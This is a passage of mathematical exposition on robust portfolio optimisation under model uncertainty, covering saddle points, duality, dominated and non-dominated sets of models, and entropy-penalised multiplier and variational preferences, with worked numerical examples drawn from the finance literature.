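Known market-wide risk can even restore the saddle point. Suppose the hedging term is $0.4\sigma$, nothing else contributes to the drift, and the stock's own volatility lies between 0.15 and 0.30. Without market-wide risk, this is the known-ratio game, and nature has to mix. If the stock also has a market-wide volatility of 0.15, the investor holds a smaller position, so the hedging benefit matters more to the payoff than the stock's own risk. Nature therefore minimises that benefit by setting the stock's own volatility to 0.15 for certain, and the game at that instant has a saddle point without mixing.

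## Which sets of models work in general financial markets?

In the stock-market examples so far, a few numbers described each model: a drift, a volatility and perhaps a rate of jumps. The robust problem then reduced to a small game at each instant. When prices follow more general random processes, this reduction is no longer available, and a model is a probability distribution over whole price paths. *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* (Föllmer, Schied and Weber, 2007) treats a financial position as a function on the set of possible scenarios, so the investor's action is the final wealth $X$, chosen from everything that trading can produce from initial wealth $x$.

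For a risk-averse investor, the convexity conditions of the minimax theorems still hold. Compactness can fail, because there are infinitely many price paths and a sequence of models can put its probability on ever more extreme ones. For example, suppose the investor knows that a stock's volatility is 0.2 and that its drift is at least 0.04, with no upper limit. A sequence of models with drifts of 1, 10, 100 and so on has no limit in the set. A log investor still has a worst case, a drift of 0.04, and holds all wealth in the stock. In other problems, the set may contain no worst-case model.

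### Sets with a reference model

A set of models is *dominated* if there is a reference model $P_0$ such that any event with probability zero under $P_0$ also has probability zero under every model in the set. Each model $P$ then has a *density* $Z$, a non-negative function of the price path such that $\mathbb E_P[X]=\mathbb E_0[ZX]$ for any payoff $X$, where $\mathbb E_P$ and $\mathbb E_0$ are averages under $P$ and $P_0$. Models that differ only in drift form a dominated set if the drift stays within known limits and the period is finite.

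Marie-Claire Quenez in 2004 and Alexander Schied and Ching-Tang Wu in 2005 solved the robust problem for such sets in general markets. They built on a theory for investors with a single model that Dmitry Kramkov and Walter Schachermayer had published in 1999. Bahchedjioglou and Shevchenko (2022), in *Minimax identity with robust utility functional for a nonconcave utility*, list Schied and Wu's three conditions on the set:

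- It is convex.
- Every event that is possible under $P_0$ is possible under at least one model in the set.
- If a sequence of densities converges in probability under $P_0$, the limit is also the density of a model in the set.

The third condition takes the place of compactness. A density must average 1 under $P_0$, so the condition rules out sequences of densities whose limit averages less than 1. The stock with no upper limit on its drift violates the condition, because its densities converge to zero as the drift increases.

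The investor's utility function must be smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave. Marginal utility must be infinite at zero wealth and fall to zero as wealth grows. The function's *asymptotic elasticity* must also be below 1, which excludes functions that are almost linear at high wealth. Källblad (2017), in *Risk- and ambiguity-averse portfolio optimization with quasiconcave utility functionals*, lists Quenez among those who concentrate on positive utility functions.

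Schied and Wu, in *Duality theory for optimal investments under model uncertainty*, do not require the models to agree about which events are possible, so their theory covers the set of all models whose density is at most $1/\lambda$. An investor who uses this set values a payoff by its average utility over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes.

Whether a set of models built around an estimate is compact depends on how one measures distance from the estimate. Suppose a model moves a probability of 0.01 onto a very rare event. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimate is 0.082 if the event has a reference probability of one in a million, and 0.220 if it is one in a trillion. The divergence grows without bound as the event gets rarer, so a limit on it prevents models from keeping a fixed amount of probability on ever rarer events. *Total variation*, the largest difference between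 two models in the probability of any event, is about 0.01 in both cases, so a limit of 0.01 on total variation still allows models to do this.

This distinction also arises in *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity*, where Guan, Liang and Ma study an investor who will also receive a payment whose distribution is uncertain. For general bounded utility functions, they assume a divergence of the first kind. They allow total variation only for utility functions that satisfy an additional compactness condition.

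### From the dual problem to the portfolio

The max-min problem is to choose a trading strategy to maximise expected utility under the worst model for that strategy. The dual problem is a single minimisation over pairs of a model and a pricing measure. Let $Y$ be the density of a pricing measure with respect to $P_0$. Any non-negative final wealth $X$ attainable by trading from initial wealth $x$ satisfies $\mathbb E_0[YX]\le x$, because no strategy gains on average under a pricing measure.

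Define $v(y)$ as the maximum of $u(w)-yw$ over all wealth levels $w$. It is the best that someone with utility $u$ can do when each unit of wealth costs $y$ units of utility. By definition, $u(w)\le v(y)+yw$ for all $w$ and $y$. Applying this to each price path, with $yY/Z$ as the cost of wealth there, gives

$$\mathbb E_P[u(X)]=\mathbb E_0[Z\,u(X)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_0\Big[Z\,v\Big(\frac{yY}{Z}\Big)\Big]+y\,\mathbb E_0[YX]\;\le\;\mathbb E_0\Big[Z\,v\Big(\frac{yY}{Z}\Big)\Big]+xy .$$

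The right-hand side does not depend on $X$, so every choice of model, pricing measure and positive number $y$ gives an upper bound on the min-max. By the duality theorem, the lowest of these bounds equals the max-min, so the min-max and the max-min are equal.

At the lowest bound, both inequalities hold with equality. Equality in the first requires the investor's marginal utility $u'(X)$ to equal $yY/Z$ on every path that the worst-case model allows, which gives the robust wealth as a formula in $Z$ and $Y$. Equality in the second requires the investor to spend the whole budget.

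For log utility, $v(y)=-\ln y-1$, and the best $y$ is $1/x$. The lowest bound is then

$$\ln x+\min_{P,\,P^*}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*),$$

where $P$ runs over the set of models and $P^*$ over the pricing measures. So nature looks for the model and the pricing measure that are closest to each other. If the set contains a fair model, the distance is zero and the investor stays out, as in the coin bet.

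Suppose a stock's price may rise, stay the same or fall over one period. A log investor with wealth 1 who stakes $h$ on a rise ends with $1+h$, 1 or $1-h$. The price moves with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and if it moves, it rises with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. A pricing measure must make rises and falls equally likely but can give any chance to a price that stays the same. The market is therefore *incomplete*, meaning that it has more than one pricing measure and that some payoffs are out of reach. The closest pair is:

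| Price | Worst-case model $P$ | Pricing measure $P^*$ | Robust wealth $P/P^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| stays the same | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| falls | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The last column gives the wealth $X$ that solves $u'(X)=yY/Z$. A stake of 0.2 produces exactly this wealth, so it is the robust portfolio. The distance between the two columns, 0.0081, is the guaranteed expected utility. In continuous time, finding the portfolio takes more work. If there is a single pricing measure, wealth at any date is the expected value of $X$ under that measure given the prices so far, and the investor holds the number of shares that reproduces the movements of this wealth.

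In an incomplete market with infinitely many price paths, the closest pricing measure may not exist, even for a single model, as Azevedo and colleagues note. The dual problem therefore takes $Y$ from a larger class that includes the limits of pricing measures. Källblad shows that, under a compactness condition, this problem has a solution $(Z,Y)$ for each $y$. A saddle point then exists exactly when some positive $y$ gives the lowest bound. Such a $y$ always exists for the maxmin rule, and the theorem covers a wide family of ambiguity-averse preferences.

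### When the worst-case model rules out a possible event

Suppose tickets on three outcomes, A, B and C, cost $\tfrac13$ each and pay 1 if their outcome occurs. An investor with wealth 1 has utility $\sqrt w$. One model gives A, B and C probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, another gives them 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and the set of models contains all mixtures of the two. The worst case is the first model, under which C never happens. The robust investor buys 2.08 tickets on A, 0.92 on B and none on C. The expected utility is 1.249 under the first model and 1.297 under the second.

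An investor who trusted the first model alone would sell as many tickets on C as possible, because under that model each sale brings in $\tfrac13$ and never costs anything. Schied and Wu point out that such riskless profits can exist under the least favourable model when the models disagree about which events are possible. The robust problem therefore reduces to an ordinary problem under the least favourable model only if the investor keeps the rule that wealth may not be negative under any model. Källblad builds this rule into the ordinary problem.

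This difficulty would not arise in the ticket market with log utility. The optimal portfolio under a model that rules out C leaves no wealth in that outcome, so its expected utility is minus infinity under the second model, which gives C positive probability. The first model therefore cannot be the worst case. With square-root utility, zero wealth has a finite utility of zero, so this argument does not apply.

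In an incomplete market, the formula for the robust wealth does not specify an amount for price paths that the worst-case model rules out, and there may be no trading strategy that produces exactly the amounts it gives for other paths. Källblad cites a construction by Schied that uses a strategy whose final wealth is at least the required amount.

### Knowing only an average

Some natural sets of models violate the closedness condition. Suppose an investor knows only that the mean of a quantity $h$, such as a final stock price, is at least a certain level. Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona (2014), in *Robust utility maximization without model compactness*, show that the densities of such a set are not closed if $h$ is unbounded. For example, let $h$ have an exponential distribution with mean 1 under the reference model, and let the investor believe that its mean is at least 1.2. The set contains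 the reference model conditioned on $h\ge10$, on $h\ge20$, and so on. Each of these models has a density that is zero outside its event, and the events become ever rarer, so the densities converge to zero, which is not the density of any model.

A saddle point can exist all the same. Let the reference model also be the only pricing measure, and let the investor have wealth 1 and utility $\sqrt w$. The dual problem is then to minimise $\mathbb E_0[Z^2]$, and its solution is $Z=0.8+0.2h$. The robust wealth is

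$$X=\frac{(0.8+0.2h)^2}{1.04},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E_P[\sqrt X]=\frac{0.8+0.2\,\mathbb E_P[h]}{\sqrt{1.04}} .$$

This expected utility is at least 1.0198 under every model in which $h$ averages at least 1.2. Under the worst-case model the average is exactly 1.2, and 1.0198 is the best the investor could do. Utility is linear in $h$, so the investor needs to know only the average of $h$ under the model.

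Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona generalise this to sets that contain all the limits of their members in a sense suited to the investor's utility function, which is a weaker requirement than Schied and Wu's. Their assumptions cover power utility $w^\alpha/\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the max-min equals the min-max and a robust strategy exists. If the market is *complete*, meaning it has only one pricing measure, a saddle point also exists. When finitely many averages define the set, finding the worst-case model requires solving for only finitely many unknowns, as with the two numbers above.

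Their proof of the saddle point does not extend to incomplete markets. It requires the space containing the densities to be *reflexive*, which guarantees that every bounded sequence has a weakly convergent subsequence. They prove that this space is not reflexive in most incomplete markets, including those driven by Brownian motion. Other methods might still find a worst-case model in a particular incomplete market.

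The worst-case model also depends on the utility function here. For $w^{1/3}$ the investor minimises $\mathbb E_0[Z^{3/2}]$, and the worst density is approximately $(0.904+0.092h)^2$, which is quadratic in $h$ instead of linear. But for a coin whose chance of heads lies in an interval, the worst case for every risk-averse bettor is the coin closest to fair. Schied's *Optimal investments for robust utility functionals in complete market models* (2004) shows that when a set has a least favourable model, meaning one that is worst for every risk-averse investor, the robust problem is equivalent to an ordinary problem under that model. Anne Gundel reduces the robust problem to an ordinary one through the *reverse f-projection*, a closest model under a distance that generalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

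### Why densities fail when volatility is unknown

A continuous-time price path determines its volatility, so models with different constant volatilities give probability one to disjoint sets of paths. If the volatility can be any constant between 0.15 and 0.25, a reference model would need to give positive probability to every one of these sets. This is impossible because there are uncountably many of them, and a model can give positive probability to only countably many disjoint sets. The set of models is therefore *non-dominated*. If the volatility could only be 0.15 or 0.25, an even mixture of the two models would be a reference model.

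The usual existence proof fails when no reference model $P_0$ dominates the set. The proof takes a sequence of strategies whose guarantees approach the max-min value and forms averages of them whose final wealth converges with probability one under $P_0$. If $P_0$ dominates the set, the final wealth also converges with probability one under every model in it. Without a reference model, averages that converge under one model may not converge under another, and there may be no common limit.

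Laurent Denis and Magali Kervarec found a different route for stocks with continuous price paths. Kervarec's slides, *Risk Measures in non-dominated Models*, start from *martingale laws*, models under which prices have no drift, and bound the variance that each stock's path accumulates over any period. Azevedo and colleagues state the conditions that link the investor's set to these laws. The set must be convex and compact, in the usual topology for distributions over paths. For every model $P$ in the set there must be a permitted martingale law $P_0$ with

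$$\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{dP}{dP_0}\Big)^2\Big]\le C,$$

where $C$ is the same constant for all models, and every permitted martingale law must agree with some model in the set about which events are possible.

So each martingale law is a local reference, and the bound $C$ limits how much drift nature can add to it. In the earlier example with a drift between 0.04 and 0.10 and a volatility between 0.15 and 0.25, the ratio of drift to volatility is at most 0.67. Over ten years the average above is then at most $e^{0.444\times10}$, or about 85.

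Under these conditions Denis and Kervarec prove that the max-min equals the min-max and that a worst-case model exists. They assume a bounded utility function, so their theorem covers functions such as $\sqrt w/(1+\sqrt w)$ but not log utility or the usual power utilities.

A worst-case model is less useful here than in the dominated case. Nutz (2013), in *Utility Maximization under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time*, warns that finding one does not in general lead to an optimal portfolio. In the example above, the worst case for a log investor was a drift of 0.04 with a volatility of 0.25, and the robust share was 0.64. The investor could instead hold 0.64 as long as the measured volatility is 0.25 and switch to a share of 10 otherwise. This strategy differs from the robust one only on paths that have probability zero under the worst-case model, so it produces the same wealth under that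 model and is also a best reply to it. But if the volatility is 0.15 and the drift 0.04, its log wealth shrinks by 0.725 a year.

Matoussi and colleagues avoid the problem by using a second-order backward equation, which holds under all the models at once. It covers the unbounded utilities that Denis and Kervarec exclude, and it allows the investor to owe a bounded payment at the final date. An ordinary backward equation describes the investor's best result under one model. The solution of the second-order equation is, at every date, the worst of these results over all the models that agree with the path so far. This solution implies that the max-min and min-max values are equal, without a minimax theorem.

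The second-order equation contains an extra process, $K$, that never decreases and adds up how much better things have turned out than in the worst case. Take a log investor, a known drift of 0.04 and a volatility between 0.15 and 0.25. The guaranteed growth rate is 0.0128. If the volatility turns out to be 0.15, an investor who observes it gets a growth rate of 0.0356, so $K$ rises by 0.0228 a year. If the volatility stays at 0.25, $K$ does not rise. The equation requires that some models make the expected rise in $K$ arbitrarily small, but not that any model makes it zero, so a worst-case model may not exist.

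### A robust portfolio without a saddle point

A portfolio with the best guaranteed expected utility can exist even when there is no worst-case model. Nutz proves that such a portfolio exists in discrete time for any concave utility function that is bounded above, when wealth must stay nonnegative. The set of models may be non-dominated and need not be compact. The main requirement is that any portfolio that cannot lose under any model also cannot gain under any model, which rules out riskless profit.

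In a single period, if the permitted portfolios could grow without limit, their directions would converge to a portfolio that never loses, and this portfolio would never gain either. So, apart from portfolios that make no difference to wealth, the permitted ones form a compact set. The expected utility of a portfolio under each model can jump up at a limit but never down. The same is true of the minimum over any collection of models, so a maximum exists. For several periods, Nutz works backwards, using a set of models for each next step. Models from these sets can be combined freely, which makes the whole set rectangular.

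The bound on utility matters. Nutz's counterexample has two stocks that cost 1 each and two models:

- Under the first model, stock 1 gains or loses 1 with equal probability, and stock 2 independently gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability.
- Under the second model, stock 2 never moves. Stock 1 loses 1 half the time, and otherwise its gains are so large that any holding of it has infinite expected utility.

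The set contains all mixtures of the two. Suppose initial wealth is 1 and utility is $\sqrt w$. The best portfolio under the first model holds half a share of stock 2 and none of stock 1, and its expected utility is 1.0607. Under the second model its expected utility is 1, because stock 2 does not move. But adding any positive amount of stock 1 makes expected utility under the second model infinite, so only the first model then limits the guaranteed expected utility.

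| Shares of stock 1 (with half a share of stock 2) | Guaranteed expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0586 |
| 0.01 | 1.0606 |
| smaller and smaller | approaches 1.0607 |

The guarantee rises as the holding of stock 1 shrinks toward zero but drops to 1 at zero, so no portfolio is best. The min-max is also 1.0607, and the first model attains it. There is a worst-case model and no duality gap, but no saddle point, because no portfolio attains the max-min. Nutz shows that, with a single stock and a utility function that is finite at zero wealth, a robust portfolio always exists if the max-min is finite.

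Working backwards requires rectangular sets, which excludes sets defined by an average over the whole period. *Robust expected utility maximization with medial limits* (2017) removes this restriction in discrete time and gives a dual formula for the value. Its applications include sets defined by averages and sets of models within a given *Wasserstein distance* of a reference, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one model into the other. The proof uses *medial limits*, which assign to every bounded sequence of measurable functions a measurable limit whose average under each model equals the limit assigned to the sequence of averages. Carassus and Ferhoune point out in *Nonconcave Robust Utility Maximization under Projective Determinacy* (2024) that the existence of medial limits does not follow from the standard axioms of set theory, so the result rests on an additional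 axiom.

### Utility that is not concave

Every duality result above assumes that utility is concave. When it is not, the usual approach is to replace $u$ with its *concave envelope* $u_c$, the smallest concave function that is at least $u$ everywhere. For example, if an investor has utility 1 when wealth reaches 2 and utility 0 otherwise, the envelope is $w/2$ up to a wealth of 2 and 1 above it.

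Bahchedjioglou and Shevchenko compare the problems for $u$ and $u_c$ in a complete market with a dominated, convex and closed set of models. The introduction to their paper announces a proof of the minimax identity for non-concave utilities. Their theorem gives less than that, and they later state that they neither prove nor refute the identity. What they establish is the chain

$$\text{max-min for }u\;\le\;\text{min-max for }u\;\le\;\text{min-max for }u_c=\text{max-min for }u_c .$$

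The final equality is the usual result for concave utility. The second inequality becomes an equality if all the models give positive probability to the same events as the reference model. Because the probability space is atomless, an investor who knows the model and wants a wealth of 1 in some event can split the event in two and have 2 in one part and 0 in the other, at the same cost and with the same expected value of $u_c$. Wealth then never lies where $u_c$ is above $u$, so an investor who knows the model does as well with $u$ as with $u_c$.

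Only the first inequality compares the two values for $u$, and it can be strict even in an atomless space. Let the reference model be the pricing measure, and let the set contain every model whose density lies between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$. An investor with wealth 1 and a target of 2 can reach the target only on an event with reference probability at most $\tfrac12$. For any such event, some model in the set halves its probability, so the max-min is $\tfrac14$. If the model is chosen first, the reference model is the worst for the investor, and the min-max is $\tfrac12$.

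| Investor with wealth 1 and a target of 2 | Max-min | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| target utility | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| concave envelope of the target utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| target utility, with a fair coin of known odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The investor is using the stock market as a randomising device, and nature controls its odds. A fair coin outside the market closes the gap. The investor picks an event with a reference probability of $\tfrac12$ and tosses the coin to choose whether to bet on the event or its complement. This strategy reaches the target with probability $\tfrac12$ under every model.

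The identity still holds if the set consists of all mixtures of finitely many models in an atomless space. A theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov then lets the investor divide each event in proportions that are the same under every model. Any wealth that is optimal for the envelope therefore has a counterpart with the same guarantee for $u$, so the two values are equal. For any set of models, they are also equal if the robust wealth for the envelope never lies where $u_c$ exceeds $u$. Bahchedjioglou and Shevchenko prove the same chain for an investor whose wealth cannot exceed a random cap, provided that enough randomness remains once the cap is known.

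A robust strategy can exist whether or not the identity holds. Carassus and Ferhoune prove this in discrete time for non-concave utility functions whose value at a limit may jump up but not down. These include S-shaped functions, which are convex below some wealth level and concave above it. The set of models may be non-dominated, and wealth may be negative. Their proof works directly with the investor's problem and does not produce a worst-case model. Like the argument with medial limits, it uses an axiom beyond the standard ones. This axiom, projective determinacy, states that in certain infinite games one of the two players has a winning strategy.

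## Does penalising distant models keep the saddle point?

Every set of models so far has either fully included a model or excluded it. For example, a coin bettor who allowed a Kullback-Leibler divergence of up to 0.0051 from a reference chance of 0.6 treated a chance of 0.55 the same as 0.6 and ignored 0.54. A softer rule takes the worst case over all models after adding to each model's expected utility a penalty for its distance from the reference. If the penalty is convex in the model, the saddle point remains, and in one problem with unknown volatility a large enough penalty restores a missing saddle point.

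### A price on distance

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed the best-known version, called *multiplier preferences*. Let $U_a$ be the utility that action $a$ yields, which depends on the outcome. The agent has a reference model $P_0$ and values the action at

$$V(a)=\min_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[U_a]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\Big\},$$

where $\theta>0$ is the price of distance. Economists usually call the divergence *relative entropy* here. A high $\theta$ means that the agent trusts the reference model, and as $\theta$ grows without limit the rule becomes ordinary expected utility under $P_0$.

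The minimum has a closed form. Define a model $P^a$ that shifts probability towards outcomes with low utility:

$$P^a(\omega)=\frac{P_0(\omega)\,e^{-U_a(\omega)/\theta}}{\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-U_a/\theta}\big]} .$$

Writing out the divergence of any model $P$ from $P^a$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_P[U_a]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=-\theta\ln\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-U_a/\theta}\big]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^a).$$

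The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $P=P^a$. So $P^a$ is the only worst-case model for the action, and

$$V(a)=-\theta\ln\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-U_a/\theta}\big].$$

The formula no longer contains the set of models. The agent ranks actions by the average of $-e^{-U_a/\theta}$ under the reference model $P_0$, as would someone who trusted $P_0$ completely and had a more concave utility function.

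### The coin bet with a price

Take the investor with wealth 1 and logarithmic utility who stakes $h$ on heads at even odds. Let the reference chance of heads be 0.6 and $\theta=1$. Then $e^{-U_a}$ is 1 divided by final wealth, so

$$V(h)=-\ln\Big(\frac{0.6}{1+h}+\frac{0.4}{1-h}\Big).$$

This is highest when $\frac{1+h}{1-h}=\sqrt{1.5}$, which gives $h\approx0.101$, about half the stake of 0.2 that full trust would justify. The formula for $P^a$ gives a worst-case chance of heads of

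$$p=\frac{0.6/1.101}{0.6/1.101+0.4/0.899}\approx0.5505 .$$

A log investor who knew that $p$ was 0.5505 would stake $2p-1\approx0.101$, so the stake and the model are best replies to each other. The value, 0.0102, is the sum of 0.0051 in expected utility and a penalty of 0.0050, up to rounding.

| Price $\theta$ | Stake on heads | Worst-case $p$ | Divergence from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (full trust) | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0 |
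| 4 | 0.161 | 0.580 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.5505 | 0.0050 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.520 | 0.0130 |

This investor still bets a little however small $\theta > 0$ is, whereas a maxmin investor whose set includes the fair coin stays out. Nature incurs a fixed penalty of $0.0204\,\theta$ for moving $p$ from 0.6 to 0.5, but the harm this does to the investor shrinks with the stake. When the stake is small enough, the penalty exceeds the harm, so nature stays near 0.6, where the bet is favourable. The range of prices at which a maxmin agent neither buys nor sells a ticket therefore shrinks, under the penalty, to a single price, the reference probability.

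### Where the saddle point comes from

The payoff is now expected utility plus a relative-entropy penalty. Expected utility is still linear in the model and relative entropy is strictly convex in it, so their sum is strictly convex in the model. The penalty doesn't depend on the agent's action, so if the payoff was concave in the stake before, it still is.

Compactness also holds if utility is bounded. The penalty is zero at $P_0$, so the divergence of a worst-case model is at most the range of utility divided by $\theta$, and the models within any such limit form a compact set. The max-min then equals the min-max by Sion's theorem. Because the payoff is strictly convex in the model, each action has only one worst-case model.

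Convexity in the model has to be checked when the agent's objective is not an expectation. Mean minus variance is not linear in the model, but it is convex, because the variance of a mixture of two models is at least the average of their variances. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (2026) finds a saddle point for an investor with this kind of objective and an entropy penalty, and the worst-case model is again the reference model with exponential weights. Delarue and Lavigne (2026), in *Robust mean field control*, let the cost be a nonlinear function of all its possible realisations, for example through the distribution of the state. They need suitable convexity and concavity assumptions to prove that a solution exists and is unique.

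Penalising distant models does not by itself produce a saddle point when the agent's actions are indivisible. Suppose the agent guesses the colour of a ball drawn from the unknown urn, with a reference share of one half, $\theta=1$, and utility 1 for a correct guess. If the agent moves first, either colour is worth $-\ln\big(\tfrac12e^{-1}+\tfrac12\big)\approx0.380$. If nature moves first, it stays at one half, and the agent gets 0.5. The gap of 0.12 closes only if the agent can toss a coin whose result nature cannot respond to.

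If the penalty on models isn't convex, the max-min value can be lower than the min-max value. The two-machine coin is an extreme case, with a penalty of zero at 0.4 and 0.6 and infinity everywhere else. Replacing the penalty with its *convex envelope*, the largest convex function that never exceeds it, leaves the value of every action unchanged, just as convexifying a set did.

### Variational preferences

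Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, found the axioms for the whole family of such rules. In their *variational preferences* the agent values an act $f$ at

$$\min_P\Big\{\int u(f)\,dP+c(P)\Big\},$$

where the price $c$ is convex, lower semicontinuous and zero for at least one model. Setting $c=\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ gives multiplier preferences. Setting $c$ to zero on a closed convex set and to infinity outside it gives maxmin expected utility.

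The maxmin rule satisfies certainty-independence, so shrinking all utilities in the same proportion never changes a choice. It can change a choice when distant models are penalised. Suppose the multiplier agent of the last example may take a sure 0.4 instead of betting on a colour. The bet is worth 0.380, so the agent takes the sure payoff. Halving all utilities makes the bet worth 0.219 and the sure payoff 0.2, so the agent bets. With smaller stakes, a distant model lowers expected utility by less but carries the same penalty, so doubt matters less. Maccheroni and colleagues' axiom therefore requires only that the ranking of two mixtures stay the same when another constant act replaces the one in both, with the proportions unchanged.

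Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) shows that relative entropy is the only measure of distance for which variational preferences satisfy Savage's *sure-thing principle*. The principle requires that if two acts agree on some event, their ranking does not depend on what they give there. The theorem assumes at least three disjoint events that matter to the agent.

Bets on unknown odds alone therefore cannot reveal the agent's doubt. A log investor with $\theta=1$ stakes exactly as much on the coin as an investor with relative risk aversion of 2 who fully trusts $p=0.6$. Bets with known odds separate the two, because the doubter treats those as an ordinary log investor would. Strzalecki suggests measuring $\theta$ by finding the sure amount that a person would accept in place of a bet on the known urn, which fixes the utility function, and then the amount for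 the unknown urn, which fixes $\theta$. A value of $\theta$ has no meaning without the utility function, since doubling all utilities requires doubling $\theta$ to represent the same preferences.

### A price or a limit

A saddle point of the priced problem is also a saddle point of a maxmin problem. Let $(a^*,P^*)$ be the priced saddle point, and let the new set contain every model whose divergence from $P_0$ is at most $\eta=\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_0)$. Since $P^*$ is nature's best reply to $a^*$, any model $P$ in this set satisfies

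$$\mathbb E_P[U_{a^*}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{P^*}[U_{a^*}]+\theta\big(\eta-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\big)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{P^*}[U_{a^*}].$$

$P^*$ is the worst model in the set for $a^*$, and $a^*$ is still the best reply to $P^*$ because the penalty is constant once the model is fixed. For the coin with $\theta=1$, the matching limit on distance is 0.0050. Aboussalah finds the same exponential form for the worst-case model against the robust portfolio when the investor faces a limit on distance instead of a penalty.

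Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, a draft of an article published in 2006, study how to convert a limit on model distance into a penalty weight, and the reverse. Converting a limit into a penalty weight does not require a saddle point. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier on the limit, which is the rate at which the guarantee falls as the limit rises. For the coin, the multiplier is 1 at a limit of 0.0050 and reaches 0 at 0.0204, where the set first includes the fair coin. To convert a penalty weight into a limit, they assume that the order of maximisation and minimisation does not matter. Without that assumption, some penalised problems may have no matching limit. Guan and colleagues prove a similar link for their investor with a payment of uncertain distribution, and they note that the link does not need concave utility.

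A penalty and its matching limit agree for one problem at a time. If $\theta$ stays at 1 and the reference chance of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the investor stakes 0.21 and the matching limit rises from 0.0050 to 0.0207. An investor who kept the limit at 0.0050 would stake 0.31. A better bet leads to a larger stake, so nature gains more from each distortion. Nature therefore distorts the model more when $\theta$ is fixed, but a fixed limit prevents this.

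### Committing at the start or choosing as time passes

Relative entropy adds up over time, so when divergence is penalised, the penalty already incurred does not affect later choices. An agent who solves the problem again tomorrow faces the same penalty per unit of divergence and reaches the same plan. Under a limit on total divergence, the agent would also have to track how much divergence is still allowed.

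Hansen and colleagues work in continuous time. Nature replaces each Brownian increment $dW$ by $dW+g\,dt$ and pays $\tfrac12\theta g^2$ per unit of time. For a log investor with a share $\pi$ in a stock and a zero interest rate, the game at one instant has the payoff

$$\pi(\mu+\sigma g)-\tfrac12\pi^2\sigma^2+\tfrac12\theta g^2 .$$

Nature's best reply is $g=-\pi\sigma/\theta$. With a drift of 0.07, a volatility of 0.2 and $\theta=1$, the robust share is 0.875, half the usual 1.75. Nature lowers the drift to 0.035, and the ordinary best share at that drift is also 0.875.

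Their *Bellman-Isaacs condition*, which is the Isaacs condition with the penalty included, requires the max-min and min-max of this one-instant game to agree at the value function. They use a theorem of Wendell Fleming and Panagiotis Souganidis to conclude that, under this condition, the game has the same value and the same course of play whether both sides commit to complete plans at date zero or each chooses at every instant as a function of the current state.

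They give three ways to check the condition:

- The agent's choice has no binding constraints, and the first-order conditions of the two sides have a unique solution that is enough for an optimum.
- The agent's choice does not affect the volatility of the state, so nature's best reply does not depend on it. A saver with risky income who chooses only how much to consume is an example.
- The payoff has the right shape for Fan's theorem, for example because it is concave in the agent's choice. The stock investor satisfies this one.

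The worst-case distortion may depend on the state, which the agent can influence. In an ordinary problem with a known model, however, the agent must take the distortion as given. Hansen and colleagues therefore make it depend on a copy of the state that evolves as the real one does in equilibrium but does not respond to the agent's choices. The robust plan is then optimal for someone who believes the resulting model.

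### A price on volatility

An entropy penalty cannot assign a finite value to a change in volatility because, as Hansen and colleagues note, a model with finite relative entropy can alter only the drift of a Brownian process. Guo, Langrené and colleagues (2019), in *Robust utility maximization under model uncertainty via a penalization approach*, penalise market parameters directly. Nature incurs a penalty of $\lambda F$ per unit of time, where $F$ is a convex function of the covariance matrix of returns. They prove that the max-min and min-max are equal when the possible covariance matrices and the permitted portfolios form compact convex sets, and that the value is the unique viscosity solution of an HJBI equation.

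For one stock and log utility they use $F=(\sigma-\sigma_0)^2$, which is convex in the variance $\sigma^2$. With a drift of 0.07 and $\sigma_0=0.2$, their formulas give:

| Price $\lambda$ | Worst-case volatility | Share in the stock |
|---|---|---|
| no limit (full trust) | 0.200 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.203 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.80 |

The same price can repair the game without a saddle point in which the stock's drift was always $0.4\sigma$. With the price added and $\sigma_0=0.2$, the payoff is

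$$0.08-\tfrac12(\sigma\pi-0.4)^2+\lambda(\sigma-0.2)^2 .$$

At a share of 2 this equals $0.08+(\lambda-2)(\sigma-0.2)^2$. If $\lambda$ is at least 2, keeping volatility at 0.2 is optimal for nature, and a share of 2 is optimal for the investor at that volatility, so the two form a saddle point. If $\lambda$ is below 2, nature moves away from 0.2 and there is no saddle point. A weakness of penalising distant models is that when $\lambda$ is above 2, the investor behaves exactly like one with no doubt about volatility.

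Guo and colleagues tested their method on 1,007 overlapping one-year portfolios that started between 2015 and 2019. Each held the S&P 500 index, a gold fund and a riskless asset paying 1.5 per cent. They used log utility and estimated the covariance matrix from the previous five years of daily returns. When the penalty on distant models was very low, the value of the robust portfolios hardly changed over the year. As the penalty rose, their average utility climbed to a peak and then settled towards that of the non-robust portfolios.

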